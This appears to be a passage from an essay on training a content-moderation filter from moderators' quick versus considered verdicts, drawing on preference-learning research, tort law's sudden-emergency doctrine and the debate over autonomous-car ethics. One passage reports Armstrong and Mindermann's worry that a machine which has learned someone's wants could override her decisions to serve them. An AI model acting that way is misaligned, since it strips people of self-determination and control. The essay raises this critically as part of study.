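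People can also signal a considered preference without writing a careful label. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user whose System 2 decides whether to open an item and whose System 1 decides how long she stays. Suppose tempting items hold her for 10 minutes and worthwhile ones for 4. An algorithm that maximises the time she spends has a reason to stop recommending tempting items only if she refuses more than 60% of them, so she has to give up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later. Shirali proves that she can steer the algorithm much more easily if she can send a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click that brings no direct benefit. The developer of the filter could similarly add a "not sure" button that takes the moderator an extra second, and send the messages she marks for a longer review.

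Following the considered verdict is difficult partly because reflection has no natural end. The moderator leaves the message up after ten minutes of thought, but she might remove it after a night's sleep. Kleinberg and colleagues define preferences as what people would choose with more deliberation, and concede that nobody can hope to measure true preferences.

Whoever decides which verdicts are biased gains power over the people who gave them. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, ask whether people's "true" values correspond to anything real, and whether someone could use corrections for bias to remove inconvenient feedback. A company that wants to remove less content, for instance, could dismiss its moderators' quick verdicts as System 1 errors. Armstrong and Mindermann raise the further worry that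 if a machine has learned what someone wants, and she sometimes acts against it, the machine can serve those wants better by taking the decision away from her. They note that their mathematics doesn't yet capture self-determination, which is what most people would object to losing.

Some corrections are much less contentious. People click on the top search results partly because of their position, and search engines can correct for this without a theory of users' broader goals. The moderator's case is harder because her two verdicts may reflect different views of what a platform owes its users.

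### Knowledge in quick verdicts

A moderator who has read thousands of threats may react to a turn of phrase without being able to say what is wrong with it. If she deliberates for ten minutes, she may discount that reaction because she can't justify it. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that automatic responses can be better than deliberate ones, sometimes substantially, when people have had enough practice in a fairly predictable environment.

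In their paper on simulated driving, Sütfeld and colleagues describe a mechanism, proposed by the psychologist Fiery Cushman, that could explain this. One mental process learns from experience how good or bad each kind of action is, and another predicts the outcome of the action at hand. On this account, people recoil from pushing a stranger off a bridge because they have learned that pushing people is bad, whatever it would achieve this time. A gut reaction would then summarise many earlier cases, which is useful when predictions are unreliable, as they are when a moderator guesses a stranger's intentions from a thread, but less so when the current case differs from the earlier ones.

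System 2's goals are not always obviously better, even though they seem so in the dieter's case. Peysakhovich suggests extending the model to cooperation, where System 1 may have learned to be generous and System 2 may maximise the person's own reward. A developer who still assumed that System 2's utility is the true one would conclude that a generous person really wants to keep her money. Experiments have found little sign that haste makes people more generous, but the example shows that a slow judgment is not good by definition.

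People who have time to think can also use it to find excuses. In the punishment experiments, people who had to consider whether punishing would be profitable became less likely to punish others for cheating. A moderator with ten minutes to decide may realise that a removal will lead to an appeal she will have to handle. This is less of a concern with raters who are paid by the hour and gain nothing from either verdict.

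The main weakness of the case for intuition is that practice builds skill only when people find out whether they were right, and moderators seldom learn whether a message led to violence. Even trained experts can miss obvious things. In one study that Kleinberg and colleagues cite, many radiologists missed a picture of a gorilla on an X-ray. Automatic judgments are also more likely to favour people's own group, as the movie experiments suggested.

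A quick verdict can still be worth keeping when it is less accurate overall. Suppose the moderator's quick verdicts are right 80% of the time, her considered ones 90%, and the two kinds of error are independent. When her verdicts on a message differ, the chance that the considered one is right is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8} \approx 69\%$$

If the developer always followed the considered verdict, he would be wrong in almost a third of these cases. He should therefore keep both verdicts and check them against what happens later, using evidence such as successful appeals or police reports. If quick verdicts turn out to be more accurate on veiled threats, he can train the filter on quick verdicts for those messages and on considered verdicts for the rest. Later events can show whether a message was a real threat, but not whether a platform should allow a cruel joke.

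A person could also reflect on the intuition itself. *Reflecti-Mate* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and Hung, 2026) describes a chat agent for people facing major life decisions. It encourages them to elaborate on their emotional and intuitive thoughts as well as their reasons, without treating the reasons as more important. Before she reads the thread, a moderator could similarly note which words made her want to remove the message. The developer would then know whether she later found an innocent explanation for those words or just stopped thinking about them.

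### Verdicts that depend on the question

Choosing between the moderator's verdicts assumes that at least one of them expresses a value she already had. But she may have formed each verdict only when asked for it. Blair and colleagues, who built the reflective dialogue about respect, hold that people rarely have ready-made preferences in new situations and instead form them by reflecting. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which changing the order of questions changed how people assessed their own values, and another study in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods.

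Moral judgments can also change with how a dilemma is presented. In one experiment that Pucci and Gagliardi review, 40 people faced the trolley dilemma in virtual reality and as text. In virtual reality, 95% of choices were utilitarian, compared with 76% in text. *Goodness behind a wheel*, a paper on moral judgment in simulated traffic, warns that sacrificial dilemmas are especially sensitive to wording. If the medium or the wording can change a judgment, there may be no deeper answer that more thought would uncover.

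But not every judgment is so unstable. Sütfeld and colleagues, for example, got similar answers to traffic dilemmas in text and in virtual reality. Even when people construct a preference on the spot, some ways of constructing it are better than others. A learning system has more reason to follow a verdict that the moderator reaches after reading the thread than one based on a misread word, whether or not she had a view beforehand. Blair and colleagues cite evidence that prompting people to reflect on trade-offs makes their stated preferences more stable.

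The filter's developer could ask moderators whether a message is a threat, whether the platform should remove it, and whether they would want a friend to receive it, then repeat the questions a week later. The filter could learn a firm verdict when the answers agree and send the message to a person when they don't.

This procedure still contains value judgments. If the three questions lead to removal 80%, 50% and 20% of the time, the average is 50%, but it rises to 65% if the developer leaves out the third question. Handing a message to a moderator isn't neutral either, because the message must be visible or hidden while it waits. The developer can't base these choices on people's answers if the answers change with the question, so someone has to make the choices and take responsibility for them.

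### Excusing an act and choosing a rule

All these approaches aim to copy the moderator's verdict on a single message. But the filter will apply the same policy to every message it can't tell apart from that one. If it checks 10 million messages a day, a one-in-a-million case comes up ten times a day. The developer is therefore choosing a rule, and has months to choose it.

Courts distinguish between people who had time to think and people who didn't. In a typical case, *Myhaver v. Knutson* (1997), Elmo Knutson was driving through Phoenix when another car turned into his lane and came towards him. He accelerated, swerved left across the double yellow line, and hit Bruce Myhaver's pickup, seriously injuring Myhaver. The trial judge told the jury that it could find Knutson not negligent if he had reacted reasonably to a sudden emergency, even if a better choice was obvious in hindsight. The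 jury found him not liable, and the Supreme Court of Arizona upheld the verdict.

Under the doctrine of *sudden emergency*, people in sudden danger need not use "the same judgment that would be required if there were more time", in the words of North Carolina's model jury instruction (N.C.P.I.-Civil, *Negligence Issue*, 2022). *The Sudden Emergency Doctrine in Florida*, a law review article, explains that the doctrine is not an exception to the usual standard of care. Courts always ask what a reasonable person would have done in the circumstances, and lack of time is one of them. Many judges think that a separate instruction gives the emergency too much weight. The Supreme Court of Arkansas abolished its version as inherently confusing in *Wiles v. Webb* (1997), and the Arizona court told trial judges to use theirs only in rare cases.

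The doctrine excuses the person without endorsing the choice. The jury's verdict on Knutson is no reason to program cars to swerve into oncoming traffic. Similarly, a moderator who removes a joke after one second may have done nothing wrong, but her label can still be a bad example for training the filter.

The doctrine also has two limits that would count against a developer. Drivers can't use it for emergencies they should have expected, such as a child running into the street, or for emergencies their own negligence helped cause. A filter's developer knows that ambiguous threats will arrive every day and usually chooses how long the filter has to respond. This is an analogy, since these cases concern the negligence of individual people, and courts may judge AI products by other rules. But an essay published by Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society draws the same moral distinction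 for self-driving cars. Drivers may deserve forgiveness for a bad split-second decision, but programmers bear more responsibility because they have time to get it right.

### Should cars copy drivers?

Lin writes in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars* that self-driving cars will have to replicate human decision-making or improve on it. Researchers disagree about which to aim for. In their 2017 driving paper, Sütfeld and colleagues argued that moral judgment depends so much on context that a car's ethics should be based on what people decide in the same context, which for drivers means having only seconds to choose.

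The philosopher Geoff Keeling made two objections in *Commentary* (2017). One was that Sütfeld and colleagues seemed to assume *particularism*, the view that no set of general principles determines what is right in every situation. People's intuitions vary with context, but that doesn't show that what is right varies too, because some intuitions could be mistaken.

Keeling also objected that facts about what drivers do can't establish what cars ought to do. Anyone who wants cars to copy drivers has to add the moral claim that snap judgments determine what is right in a collision, and Keeling saw no reason to believe it. He argued that critical thinking breaks down in a life-or-death moment, but that the people who design a car's software aren't in one. He suggested that they start from one of the best moral theories, such as utilitarianism or contractualism, which judges actions by principles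 that people could agree on.

Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2018), in *Response*, denied relying on particularism. They had only argued that to learn how people judge a situation, researchers should test them in a similar one. They also pointed out that drivers given 4 seconds chose consistently, which doesn't look like a breakdown of thought. Moral theories disagree with one another and can have strange results. A utilitarian car might aim for a cyclist wearing a helmet over one without, because she is more likely to survive, and so punish her for being careful.

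The drivers' consistency shows that their choices weren't random, but it doesn't answer Keeling's objection about facts and values, because people can consistently make the same moral mistake. But Sütfeld and colleagues are right that a general theory often doesn't supply the numbers a car needs. In their 2017 paper, they ask what a car should do if it can avoid a 5% risk of injuring a person only by almost certainly killing a dog. The two options are equally bad if injuring a person is about 20 times as bad as killing a dog, so a designer who knows only that people matter more than dogs still needs some way to decide whether the right figure is higher or lower.

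By 2018, the two sides were closer than the exchange suggests. Sütfeld and colleagues proposed using people's choices as starting values, which designers could then change to comply with the law or a moral theory. Designers could also remove a factor, so a car could ignore a pedestrian's age even if drivers didn't. Keeling would still object to starting with snap judgments, but the proposal doesn't require them. A designer could get the starting values from people who had as much time as they wanted to decide.

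### A rule for the filter

To train the filter this way, the developer would ask people about the whole group of messages that the filter can't tell apart. In the earlier example, where 60% of such messages are jokes and 40% are real threats, the payoffs favour handing them all off, which matches neither of the moderator's verdicts.

Her judgments are still useful for setting the payoffs. If moderators are so overworked that handing a message off is worth −0.5 instead of 0.5, leaving everything up becomes the best rule, at −0.2. Someone has to decide how bad it is to delete a joke, miss a threat or make a frightened person wait. Quick and considered answers may differ here too, so the original problem remains when people judge the rule, but they have time to hear from moderators and from people who have received threats, and to change the rule if it works badly.

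A rule made in advance can also miss what a moderator would notice in the moment, such as a sender mentioning the same car park three times in a week, because the people who write the rule see only percentages. The developer should let moderators overrule the filter, record their reasons, and revise the rule if the same reason keeps coming up.

He should also ask whether the filter needs to respond in 30 milliseconds. Some filters that write out their reasons take about half a second, which few people would notice in a text chat. If he chose the shorter limit only to save money, he is responsible for the lack of time, much as a speeding driver is responsible for having no time to brake.
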